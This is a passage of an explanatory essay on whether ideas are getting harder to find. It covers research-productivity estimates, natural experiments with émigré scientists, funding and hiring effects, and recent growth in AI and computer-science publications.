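| Corn seed, 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 | 1.1-fold |

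Each doubling of the transistor count reduces research productivity by only 13% (β = 0.2), while each doubling of the economy's productivity reduces it by more than 90% (β = 3.4). Research productivity in chips still fell quickly because the industry went through more than twenty doublings in 43 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand drove this expansion, because better chips are useful in so many industries that companies kept increasing their research budgets even as each doubling became more expensive.

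The return of 5 also depends on measuring progress by transistor count. A chip with twice as many transistors is not necessarily twice as useful. If usefulness grew only with the cube root of the transistor count, β would be 0.6 and the return about 1.7. The gap between chips and crops therefore partly reflects the choice of measure in each field.

### What could have caused the decline

The usual explanation is that researchers find the easiest ideas first, but crowding or less able researchers could also make each percentage improvement take more effort.

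Neither of these is likely to be the whole explanation. If problems had not become harder, β would be zero and the growth rate would depend only on E^λ. Effort in chips rose 18-fold but the growth rate did not increase, so λ would have to be zero, meaning that the extra researchers achieved nothing. For the US economy, where growth slowed, λ would have to be slightly negative. Less able recruits would have to be almost useless to account for an 18-fold fall in research productivity, even before the wage correction.

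A mixture is much more plausible, but steady growth reveals only the return to research, not λ and β separately. In chips, a λ of 1 with a β of about 0.19 fits the history as well as a λ of 0.2 with a β of about 0.04. Estimating λ and β separately requires an expansion of research that happened for reasons unrelated to how hard the problems had become, such as a change in government funding.

Another explanation is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the "burden of knowledge". As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have to learn more before they can add to it. They can spend longer in training, which shortens their productive careers, or specialise more narrowly, which makes them more dependent on colleagues. Jones (2009) found that inventors were older when they first obtained a patent and that research teams had grown. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort,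 Goldschlag and colleagues object that these data do not connect inventors' age or team size to economic growth.

Longer training alone would have a modest effect. If people retire at 65 and start doing original research at 30 instead of 25, they lose an eighth of their research careers. To explain a fall in research productivity of 18-fold or more, the burden of knowledge would have to work mainly through narrower expertise and the effort of coordinating larger teams. AI that could absorb a field's literature quickly might relieve that burden, but it would not replace the easy ideas that researchers had already found.

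Ekerdt and Wu, whom Fort and colleagues cite, offer one explanation for the decline. People differ in their talent for research, and as more of them move into it from other work, the average researcher becomes less productive. Under this explanation, the decline would eventually stop, because it can continue only while research takes a growing share of the workforce. Bloom and colleagues mention two other possibilities: established companies may do more research simply to protect their market position, and governments may have cut back on basic research that other researchers relied on.

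### Is constant percentage growth the right yardstick?

Some critics accept the figures but reject the description of ideas as harder to find. DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, responded to an early version of the study, which put the increase in chip researchers at 25-fold rather than 18-fold. He noted that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so doubling density now means adding 32 million times as many transistors as the first doubling did. He found it unsurprising that this takes 25 times as many researchers. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Nintil quotes, argued that we should by default expect constant progress in science from exponentially growing inputs. The economist Thomas Philippon went further in *Additive Growth* (2022), arguing that productivity in whole economies rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages.

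Measuring progress in absolute amounts reverses the result for chips. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, each unit of research effort added more than 150,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. The change of measure makes much less difference elsewhere. The US economy's productivity has risen only about threefold since the 1930s, so the absolute gain per unit of effort still fell about 14-fold. For corn seed, the gain in bushels per acre per unit of effort fell about 30-fold. The medical results already use absolute amounts, and most show large declines.

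The two yardsticks point in opposite directions only when β is between 0 and 1, as it is for chips. This also bears on why problems should get harder faster than research tools improve, which the Nintil post leaves open. Physicists now have to build colliders, but they also have better materials and computers than Marie Curie did. In chips, better tools more than kept up with harder problems if progress is measured in transistors added, but not if it is measured in percentage growth.

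The choice of measure does not affect predictions. Whether or not the later doublings count as harder, effort grew 18-fold over the 43 years in which density doubled steadily. The same model implies that density would have grown much more slowly in percentage terms if effort had stopped growing in 1971.

The forum post *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* accepts the results of Bloom and colleagues but argues that people have also become better at finding ideas. Growth has accelerated over most of human history, which suggests that more people and better methods usually outweighed the growing difficulty, and that the slowdown of the past fifty years is the exception.

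### Could the measurements be wrong?

The Nintil post tests whether unusual spending by one company explains the result for chips. Intel dominates the industry's research spending and increased it 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, compared with 2.4-fold at its competitor AMD. But AMD later improved its processors far more quickly, so Intel might have become less efficient. Nintil therefore recalculated the figures for TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design, and its equipment suppliers. Their research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015, whether spending is adjusted for wages or consumer prices. These figures imply a return to research of about 3 over that period, lower than the 5 that Bloom and colleagues found but still far above the return for the whole economy.

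Errors in measuring progress would also have to be implausibly large to explain the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues note that understating growth by the same amount every year would not change the trend. If research productivity had stayed constant while effort rose 23-fold, economic growth would have risen from 1.5% a year in the 1930s to about 35% by the 2000s. Official statistics miss some improvements, but not on that scale.

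Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, raise a more serious objection to how Bloom and colleagues interpret their results. They rebuilt the series for the US economy with different data and a price index for research, and found that research productivity fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005, close to the original result. But Bloom and colleagues compare each period's growth with the research done in that period, and assume that the benefits of research last forever. In farming, research can take decades to have its full effect, and the benefits later wear off as pests and diseases adapt.

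Some research is then needed just to prevent yields from falling. If researchers add 15 units of useful knowledge a year while 15% of the existing stock becomes obsolete, the stock levels off at 100 units, where the additions only replace what is lost. Productivity stops growing, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it falls to zero, even though researchers still add 15 units a year.

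The delay matters less than the obsolescence. If research effort has grown at a steady rate, moving it forward by twenty years changes neither its growth rate nor the estimated trend. Obsolescence, however, offers an alternative to the view that ideas are harder to find. It fits crop protection better than chips, since an old chip design still works as well as it did when it was new. It also leads to a similar long-run prediction, because steady growth in Alston and Pardey's model requires research spending to keep growing.

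A shortage of equipment could also lower output per researcher. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk measured ideas by US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and treated researchers and research capital, such as laboratories and computers, as separate inputs. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8, which means that researchers cannot easily substitute for equipment. Output per researcher, adjusted for the capital available, rose by about 1% a year. They conclude that research capital is scarce, not ideas. Bloom and colleagues could not have detected this with their measure, which combines both inputs by cost.

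### Are ideas scarcer, or do they add less to growth?

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from economic growth. Fort and colleagues separately examine how research spending leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched US patents to census records of almost all private employers from 1977 onwards. Listed companies, which earlier studies often relied on, accounted for 63% of domestic patents at the start of the period and 55% at the end.

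Patents per dollar of research spending fell among listed companies, as older studies had found, but rose among all companies with research data, as did measures that give more weight to influential patents. Patents also became more responsive to spending. A company that doubled its research spending at the start of the period would typically have obtained about 20% more patents, compared with about 39% more for one that did so at the end. Fort and colleagues do not treat these estimates as causal, since a promising project can lead a company both to spend more and to patent more.

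They adjusted spending for consumer prices, not wages, but this does not explain why their results differ from those of Bloom and colleagues. Because skilled wages rose faster than prices, dividing by wages would have made measured effort grow more slowly and patents per unit of effort rise even more. A bigger concern is that a patent may not represent the same amount of progress as it did in 1977. Fort and colleagues reply that the link between patents and growth has not weakened. A given percentage increase in a company's stock of patents came with at least as large a rise in sales per worker in recent years as in earlier ones.

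That reply does not show that an individual patent is worth as much as before. One more patent increases a stock of ten by 10%, but a stock of a hundred by only 1%. If the same percentage increase in the stock always produces the same percentage growth, each additional patent adds less growth as the stock expands. Jones's model of recombination predicts the same thing, since it requires a rising flow of ideas because each is a smaller improvement. Percentage growth can therefore become harder to achieve even if patents become easier to obtain.

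Fort and colleagues do find a slowdown elsewhere. After they account for companies' own patents, employment, size and age, growth is lower from about 2002 onwards, possibly because companies now benefit less from one another's ideas. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, found a related pattern in US manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. The return on a company's own research rose sharply, but they infer that the results also became obsolete faster as technological competition intensified. Research could then pay off well for individual companies without speeding up growth across the economy.

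If the obstacle is turning ideas into growth, more researchers would do less for the economy than Bloom and colleagues' results suggest. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies this argument to AI systems that work as researchers. But the argument is more about national income than technical progress. The transistor figures do not rely on sales or patents, so a weaker link between ideas and growth cannot explain why each doubling came to require 18 times the effort.

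## Natural experiments that added researchers or money

Trends over time are a poor guide to what extra researchers achieve, because research effort rarely changes independently of a field's prospects. Companies hire when a field looks promising, which makes hiring look more productive than it is. Governments may instead spend more on a disease because progress has been slow, which makes spending look less productive than it is. Steady trends also do not reveal the crowding exponent λ.

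A natural experiment is an event that changes the number of researchers or their budget for reasons unrelated to how promising the research is, such as the collapse of a government. Economists compare affected fields with similar unaffected ones. If output rises by 40% in the affected fields and by 10% in the others, they attribute the 30-point difference to the event. Influences common to both groups, such as a recession, cancel out. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event, and it misses any benefit that spreads from one to the other.

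### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

The Soviet government restricted contact between its mathematicians and Western ones for decades, and the two communities came to specialise in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, more than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of whom settled in the United States. Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so American mathematicians had not chosen their subjects with it in mind.

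*The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared American mathematicians who had worked on Soviet specialities before 1990 with those who had not. The Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States equalled about 1% of the 29,392 active American mathematicians, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with seven for the Americans.

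American mathematicians in the affected fields published less. After 1992, a mathematician whose earlier work had exactly the Soviet mix of subjects wrote 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated to it. Over 17 years, that difference adds up to about a third of the average American's output, though it compares two extremes. Between 1992 and 1999, the most exposed quarter of Americans published 21% fewer papers than expected from their earlier careers, while the least exposed quarter published 39% more. The most exposed group also wrote nearly a fifth fewer papers among the 10% most cited.

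The émigrés did bring new ideas. A Soviet visitor helped Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and the share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Yet even the most exposed Americans who wrote papers with the émigrés did not increase their output of highly cited work. They only avoided the decline that others in their fields suffered.

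Based on their earlier record, the established Americans were forecast to publish 9,482 papers a year between 1992 and 1999. They published 8,875, and the émigrés' 371 brought the total to about 9,245, so there is no sign that the country's output grew. The longer-run evidence is less clear. Up to 2008, the Americans fell short of the forecast by only 149 papers a year, which is less than the standard error. The émigrés published 433 a year, and most or all of those could have been a net addition.

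The most likely reason for the early losses is a shortage of posts. In 1990–91, mathematics departments that granted doctorates employed 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates, and four years later they employed 6,147. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help absorb the newcomers, and all of them refused. Young Americans whose interests overlapped with the newcomers' became much more likely to stop publishing. Journal space was also limited. The losses were larger in countries that took in more émigrés and in those whose mathematicians competed for space in international journals. The study therefore provides little evidence about λ, because the number of people with research jobs hardly changed.

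### German Jewish chemists in the United States

In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and it extended the policy to Austria in 1938. Of 535 chemists who taught at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts and 26 went on to work in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) counted patents by US inventors other than the émigrés, and compared 60 patent classes in which the émigrés patented with 106 in which only other German chemists did.

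| | Patents per class and year, 1920–1932 | Patents per class and year, 1933–1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with émigré patents | 149 | 287 | +138 |
| Classes with patents by other German chemists only | 218 | 249 | +30 |

The difference between the two changes is 108 patents a year. It falls to 75 after Moser and her co-authors account for foreign patenting, the age of each class and agreements between companies to pool their patents. That is still 31% of the average in the comparison classes.

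The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. To check this, the economists predicted the émigrés' fields from those in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, and the estimate rose to 71%. They suggest it rose because American anti-Semitism had kept émigrés out of the most promising fields. The chemical company Du Pont, for example, turned away the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg for looking "too Jewish".

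The size of the effect is uncertain. If each class is given its own pre-1933 trend, many of the yearly estimates lose statistical significance. The increase was also greatest in the 1950s and early 1960s, decades after the dismissals. By then it would have included the work of many people besides the 26 professors, such as their collaborators and at least 34 younger German chemists who had also emigrated.

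Established American inventors did not benefit here either. Those with more of their patents in émigré fields were slightly less likely to patent after 1933. The growth came from newcomers. About 35% more inventors entered the émigrés' fields than otherwise would have, and three-quarters of the additional entrants had never patented in any of the 166 classes. The 47 people who patented jointly with an émigré had eight patents in these classes before 1933 and obtained 568 afterwards.

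### Why the two arrivals had different effects

The two results conflict less than they appear to, since incumbents did not gain in either case. The fields differed in how much room they had for new people. Mathematicians usually needed a faculty post and journal space, neither of which expanded, whereas chemists could work for companies, and the patent office sets no limit on how many patents it grants. Patent counts can therefore show growth that counts of journal papers would partly miss. The chemistry study also follows its fields for 37 years after the dismissals, long enough for a new generation to train and start inventing.

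Experienced scientists seem to have most of their influence on the next generation. The economist Fabian Waldinger, whose work Borjas and Doran cite, studied the German universities that the dismissed scientists left behind. Their former colleagues published about as much as before, but their doctoral students did worse. In American mathematics, students with a Soviet émigré as adviser later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. But students of Americans in the same specialities published less, which probably outweighed the gain. New knowledge appears to enlarge a field only when there are open positions.

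### Where a larger budget goes

More money adds researchers only if there are suitable people to hire. Goolsbee (1998) pointed out in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* that most research spending goes on pay and that the supply of scientists responds only weakly to higher pay. So when the US government spends more, a significant part of the increase goes into higher wages for much the same people. Pay rose most in occupations tied to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work and so serve as a rough comparison group, saw no such rise, as the journalist Postrel notes in *rerouting the pork barrel*.

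Goolsbee concluded that estimates which ignore increases in researchers' pay may overstate the effect of research policy by 30 to 50%. At the upper end, a programme that seems to add fifteen researchers' worth of work adds ten. Companies without government contracts must also match the higher wages, so they can afford less research of their own.

A later study by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen seems to point the other way. They examined the large increases in defence research in rich countries after 2001. According to a summary by the think tank ITIF (2019), they found that 10% more public spending on defence research raised private research spending by 4.3%. But some of that increase may have gone to higher pay for the same researchers, and only the rest would be additional research.

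Some of the money also goes to less productive people. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates the size of this effect by fitting a model to US earnings, which is less direct evidence than a natural experiment. Ekerdt and Wu found that people who left research for other graduate jobs had been earning less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. The share of the workforce in research roughly tripled between 1960 and 2017, while in their model average ability fell by 49%. Effective research effort per worker would therefore have risen by only about 53%, instead of 200%.

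Most of that decline came from the expansion of college education, not from graduates switching into research, so it may not apply to a company that raises salaries to attract experienced people. Patent records are consistent with a decline. In a 2026 appendix to their study, Ekerdt and Wu report that the patents of inventors who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those of inventors who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. They caution that differences in experience, or the growing amount that newcomers have to learn, could also explain the gap.

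A 2002 policy change in Denmark that increased the number of PhD places is closer to an experiment. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, whom Ekerdt and Wu cite, found that the average IQ of people who took PhD places fell substantially. IQ is only a rough guide to research ability, but the fall fits the model.

A funder can instead try to move existing scientists to a new topic, which is also expensive. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds medical research, sometimes offers grants for work on topics it has chosen. Kyle Myers used these offers to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. In the abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers reported that a change he considered small would require a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

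However, the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants may have been productive enough to more than offset the cost of switching. Expanding a whole profession probably lowers the average ability of its members, but a well-funded topic within it can attract some of its best people.

Despite these losses, extra money does produce useful work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used quirks in the NIH's rules for reviewing applications, which gave some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. Each additional $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 patents by private companies. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five US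 agencies. Increases outside defence raised business productivity in the long run, which implied a return of 150 to 300%.

Neither result means that output rises in proportion to funding. If a programme's first $100 million produces benefits worth $1 billion and its next $100 million adds only $250 million, the second $100 million is still an excellent investment, but it achieves a quarter as much as the first. The studies also do not separate conceptual advances from minor improvements.

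### Races and duplicated work

Even capable new researchers add little if they work on problems that others are about to solve. Such duplication is usually hard to observe, because a team that loses a race may never publish. It is easier to observe in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists in this field deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, and report when they collected their data. Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that these records make it possible to identify teams that were working on the same protein at the same time. The database also includes standard measures of the quality of each team's work.

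*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the proteins with the greatest scientific potential attracted the most competition, and that teams completed their structures faster but less well. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which supports the explanation that racing lowered quality, rather than that important proteins were harder to study. Hill and Stein estimated the cost of improving the rushed structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since the Protein Data Bank began in 1971.

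Losing a race hurts a team less than one might expect. In *Scooped!*, a companion study of more than 1,600 races between 1999 and 2017, Hill and Stein found that losing teams received 21% fewer citations. A scientist can therefore build a career on results that another team published first, even when the second version adds little to the field, though it may help by checking the first team's work.

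Racing can push λ below 1, and it can both duplicate research and lower its quality. The protein data do not give a value for λ, and a field with fewer obvious targets might have less duplication.

### From spending to research effort in AI

Leading AI companies face an acute form of the same hiring problem. Their total staff, including people who do no research, at least doubled each year from 2023 to 2025. A doctorate takes about five years, so universities could not have trained people at that rate. Many of the recruits must have come from other employers or neighbouring fields, including other parts of computer science.

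There is no agreed count of the people qualified to do this research. Far more people have a relevant degree than have helped train a leading model, and companies compete hardest for those with that experience. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer replied that only a few senior people received such offers. Offers this large are weak evidence of average pay, but they suggest that experienced researchers are very scarce.

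A company that hires a researcher from another company increases its own research effort, but not necessarily the field's. The move helps the field only if the researcher becomes more productive, for example by gaining access to more computing power. Rival companies can also duplicate one another's work unknowingly, because they keep much of their research secret. This secrecy also makes it hard to measure duplication as Hill and Stein did.

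AI companies can create as many research posts as they can pay for, so in that respect AI is more like chemistry in the 1930s than mathematics in the 1990s. But a researcher without enough computing power for experiments may be in much the same position as a mathematician without a post.

To see how pay and selection combine, suppose a company employs 100 researchers at $1 million a year each and doubles its research payroll to $200 million. Competition for staff raises everyone's pay by 30%, and the average new hire is 20% less productive than the existing researchers.

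| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on researchers | $100 million | $200 million |
| Pay per researcher | $1 million | $1.3 million |
| Number of researchers | 100 | 154 |
| Effective effort, in units of one original researcher | 100 | 143 |

Raises for the original staff take up $30 million of the extra $100 million. The other $70 million pays for 54 new hires, who do as much work as 43 of the original researchers. Effective human effort therefore rises by about 43%, not 100%.

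Pay matters more than selection in this example. Effort would have risen by 80% if pay had stayed the same, but by only 54% if the entrants had been as productive as the incumbents. The assumption about pay may be optimistic. If a 10% rise in pay attracts only about 5% more researchers, doubling the payroll raises pay by 59%, headcount by 26% and effective effort by just 21%.

Duplication then reduces the effect on progress further. With λ at 0.75, a 43% increase in effort speeds up progress by 31%, and with λ at 0.5 by 20%. The λ used here must relate progress to effective effort. A value estimated from raw spending would already reflect higher pay and less productive recruits, so using it would count those effects twice. That may partly explain why Sequeira and Neves found higher values of λ in studies that measured effort by labour.

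## Publication records in AI and computer science

AI companies keep much of their research secret, but the wider field publishes a great deal. These publications can help show whether a fast-growing workforce has produced more ideas or just more papers. Counting papers is easy but reveals little about ideas. Studies of the subjects papers cover and the earlier work they cite reveal more, though their measures also have problems.

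### More authors, more papers

The number of papers a field publishes in a year equals the number of authors times the average output per author. This holds exactly under fractional counting, which, for example, credits each of four co-authors with a quarter of a paper. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, used this equation to break down the growth of computer science on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review.

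The number of AI papers published each year equals the number of authors times the output per author. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so each factor accounts for a share of the growth. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the yearly number of papers rose about 40-fold. Growth in the number of authors accounts for 102.7% of that, more than 100% because output per author fell by 9.5%. The pattern is similar at ICLR, a leading AI conference, where submissions rose 23.9-fold between 2017 and 2025 while the number of people submitting them rose 25-fold.

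A stable average can hide large changes underneath. The table covers all computer science on arXiv and uses fractional counting.

| Authors | Number | Papers each, 2021 | Papers each, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| New since 2021 | 203,928 | – | 0.33 |
| Returned after a gap | 36,574 | – | 0.49 |
| Published in 2021 but not 2025 | 87,539 | 0.34 | – |
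| All authors in 2021 | 155,620 | 0.50 | – |
| All authors in 2025 | 308,583 | – | 0.49 |

People who published in both years raised their output by 41%. The overall average barely moved because so many newcomers arrived, each producing about a third as much as an established author.

These figures overstate how fast the research workforce has grown. About three-quarters of newcomers to computer science on arXiv had already published elsewhere. Formal publications in computer science only doubled between 2010 and 2023, while papers on arXiv rose 12-fold, partly because more researchers began posting their work there. Teams have also grown, from an average of 2.6 authors per paper to 4.8. Listing a colleague who appears on no other paper increases the number of authors and lowers the average output per author, even if the colleague did little work.

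Stable output per author would suggest that λ is 1, meaning no crowding, if every paper added the same amount of knowledge, but researchers choose how much to put into a paper. The same two years of work can become one long paper or four short ones, and if employers expect two papers a year, people will try to write two whether ideas are plentiful or scarce. Between 2021 and 2025, the numbers of papers and authors on arXiv both nearly doubled. If the average paper in 2025 contained half as many new ideas as in 2021, the total flow of ideas did not grow, but papers per author would be the same either way.

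### How AI tools change what a paper means

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announced a limit on submissions per person. Contaldi (2026) traced the increase to two changes. From 2022 to 2025, the acceleration came from computer science, especially AI. The number of papers in other fields grew by about 8% a year, close to the long-run rate, even though ChatGPT had become widely available. Growth in those fields jumped in early 2026, soon after companies released AI agents that could carry out long tasks with little supervision. Mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

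The surge was largest in fields where people can do all their research at a desk. In particle physics, the yearly growth in theoretical papers rose from 4% to 22%, while growth in experimental papers fell from 14% to 11%. The timing and the pattern across fields suggest that AI agents caused the surge, though Contaldi cannot identify which papers they helped to write or judge how good those papers are.

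Contaldi attributes two-thirds of the growth in mathematics to a larger number of distinct authors, but that number can rise without more people doing mathematics. Someone who writes one paper a year has about an 8% chance of publishing in any given month, and someone who writes two has about a 15% chance. If every mathematician doubled their output, the number of distinct authors in a single September would therefore nearly double.

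Two of the main AI categories on arXiv show no similar jump in 2026, but they had already been growing by more than 40% a year. But submissions to the ICLR conference rose from about 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. STOC's public list for 2027 contains 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, even though the organisers had limited each author to five.

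STOC's organisers are concerned about more than worthless papers. They say AI tools also make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why it matters. They now require authors to submit a video in which at least one of them explains the work. A correct proof adds to knowledge whether or not its author understands it, so some of the extra papers may represent real progress. But an author who does not understand a result will struggle to see what it makes possible next. The number of authors has also become a poorer measure of research effort, because AI systems may have done much of the work.

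Contaldi's own paper is an example. An AI agent gathered the data, analysed them and wrote a complete draft in less than four hours. Contaldi interacted with it about 60 times and estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken at least a week. At the other extreme, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* questioned the researchers behind ten submissions that were heading for rejection without review. The journal reported in September 2026 that most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own work. The editor chose papers that already looked weak, so the result does not show how common the problem is.

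Estimates of how much AI raises an individual's output vary widely. According to Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) found increases of 24% to 89% among scientists who began writing with language models. They also found that complex writing, once a sign of a better paper, had become a sign of a weaker one. Contaldi notes an important objection to the productivity estimate, which dates a scientist's adoption of AI from the first abstract in which it was detected. Scientists who submit several abstracts in a month give the detector more chances to find AI use, so its apparent start tends to coincide with a productive period. Renault and colleagues found that the same method shows an increase even when the adoption dates are fake.

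### Has computer science become narrower?

Changes in what researchers write about are more informative than the number of papers. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly researchers used these keywords by calculating the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few account for almost all uses.

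The concentration of keyword use had been flat for decades, but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. If a tenth of the keywords were popular and the rest were equally rare, this rise would mean that the popular ones' share of all uses grew from 36% to 43%.

Some of the increase could reflect the growing number of papers. Suppose ten popular keywords are each ten times as common as each of a hundred rare ones. In a small sample, where each popular keyword appears once on average, most of the keywords that appear do so only once, so they look almost equally common and the Gini coefficient is about 0.17. In a very large sample, the coefficient reflects the true difference and is 0.41, although researchers' interests are the same. Lu and colleagues checked whether the result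 depends on the number of keywords per abstract, but not whether it holds in samples of equal size. However, the literature also grew for decades before 2017 without a similar rise, so growth alone is unlikely to explain the change.

A bigger limitation is that the measure covers all of computer science. AI's share of papers rose from 40% to more than 55% between 2017 and 2025. This shift could make computer science narrower even if AI research became more varied.

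Lu and colleagues also tracked individual researchers. They divided papers into AI, systems and theory, and found that 54% of about 919,000 switches between these areas ended in AI. Up to half of all switches would end in AI even if equal numbers of people entered and left it, so the 54% implies a net movement into AI of at least 70,000 switches over 36 years. This doesn't show whether the people who moved converged on the same problems, because "AI" here includes subjects as different as face recognition and fuzzy logic.

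### Do breakthroughs exhaust their successors?

Lu and colleagues argue that if breakthroughs combine existing ideas, as in the recombination models, a field that converges on one approach may lose the ideas it needs for its next breakthrough. They argue that this has happened repeatedly in AI, and that bigger breakthroughs exhaust the supply of ideas faster.

They track ideas by the words that come into and fall out of use. They count a noun as an idea in a given year if it appears in the titles or abstracts of at least ten papers both that year and the next. They count an idea as dead when it fails this test three years in a row, and as revived if it passes again.

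By this measure, the share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, and again after the Transformer, but declined each time. The total number of active ideas also rose towards a ceiling and then fell, with a modest drop after AlexNet and a steep one after the Transformer. Another downturn has begun since large language models became popular in 2022, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this period is too short for a definite conclusion.

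Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. "Transformer" and "attention", the words most closely associated with the 2017 breakthrough, were in use long before it, so they might not count as new ideas, while a product name such as "ChatGPT" would. Lu and colleagues got similar results with phrases instead of single nouns. Using phrases can help detect new ideas named with old words, but it doesn't stop product names from being counted as ideas. A word can also fall out of use because researchers have renamed an idea or now take it for granted.

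Some decline in the number of active terms is to be expected after a surge, even if ideas are not running out. A breakthrough encourages people to coin many new terms, and a lot of them never catch on. Those that don't still count as active at first and drop out a few years later, so the total rises and then falls.

The latest downturn is especially doubtful because the data for 2025 may be incomplete. A noun can count as an idea in 2024 only if it also appears in ten papers from 2025, but Lu and colleagues used a copy of the database from December 2025. Databases take time to add recent papers, which is why Li and colleagues ended their main analysis of formal publications in 2023. If papers from 2025 were missing, some ideas would seem to disappear.

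The curves for the earlier cycles are also based on few observations. Lu and colleagues fit a curve with six adjustable parameters to each cycle, and the cycle from AlexNet to the Transformer lasted only about six years. A curve that flexible can match almost any six yearly figures. The conclusion that bigger breakthroughs lead to faster exhaustion is based on just two cycles and the beginning of a third.

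Even a perfect measure of fading ideas would not show that breakthroughs had become harder to find. Lu and colleagues count three major breakthroughs in 14 years, each more capable than the last. That is too few to estimate a rate, but there is no sign of a slowdown. The losses within computer science also seem to fall mainly outside AI. After each breakthrough, AI gained more new terms and lost fewer than other areas did, and in those areas the rate of new terms fell below its pre-2012 level.

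Lu and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in structural biology. There, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led to only a small increase in new ideas but a much larger one in active ideas, probably because it solved structures that other methods could not and so revived research that scientists had nearly abandoned. This complicates their argument, because it means a breakthrough can restore variety as well as reduce it.

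### Attention and disruption in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), whom Lu and colleagues cite, found that as fields grow, attention concentrates on an increasingly entrenched set of well-known papers. One plausible reason is that researchers who cannot read everything rely on the work that everyone else knows. Extra researchers could then have good ideas that few colleagues build on, which would lower the return to a larger workforce even if no one duplicated another's work.

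Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) found that papers and patents had become less disruptive across many fields. They measured a paper's disruptiveness by whether later work cites the paper, its sources, or both. If six later papers cite only the paper, two cite both, and two cite only the sources, the score is the first number minus the second, divided by the total, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that later researchers treat the paper as a new starting point.

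Holst and colleagues (2024) objected that missing data produced much of the decline. If a database lists no sources for a paper, later work cannot appear to cite those sources, so the paper gets the maximum score as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes past research look more disruptive than it was. Park and colleagues replied that disruptiveness still declines when they exclude these papers. Longer reference lists could also lower scores, because authors who cite more papers are more likely to cite both a paper and its sources. The decline is therefore weak evidence that conceptual advances have become rarer. A paper that builds on an earlier breakthrough can also be very valuable despite a low score.

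AI tools may concentrate attention further. Hao and colleagues (2026) studied 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. According to Castellacci and colleagues, the study found that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.84 times as many citations as others. But it also found that AI adoption reduces the range of topics by 4.6% and engagement between scientists by 22%. AI users moved towards subjects with plentiful data.

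AI may not have caused the threefold difference in output, because productive and well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner. The narrowing is small by comparison, and it concerns the range of subjects rather than the quality of ideas within them. But it suggests that the extra papers are mostly in areas researchers were already exploring, which is some evidence that three times as many papers would not contain three times as many ideas.

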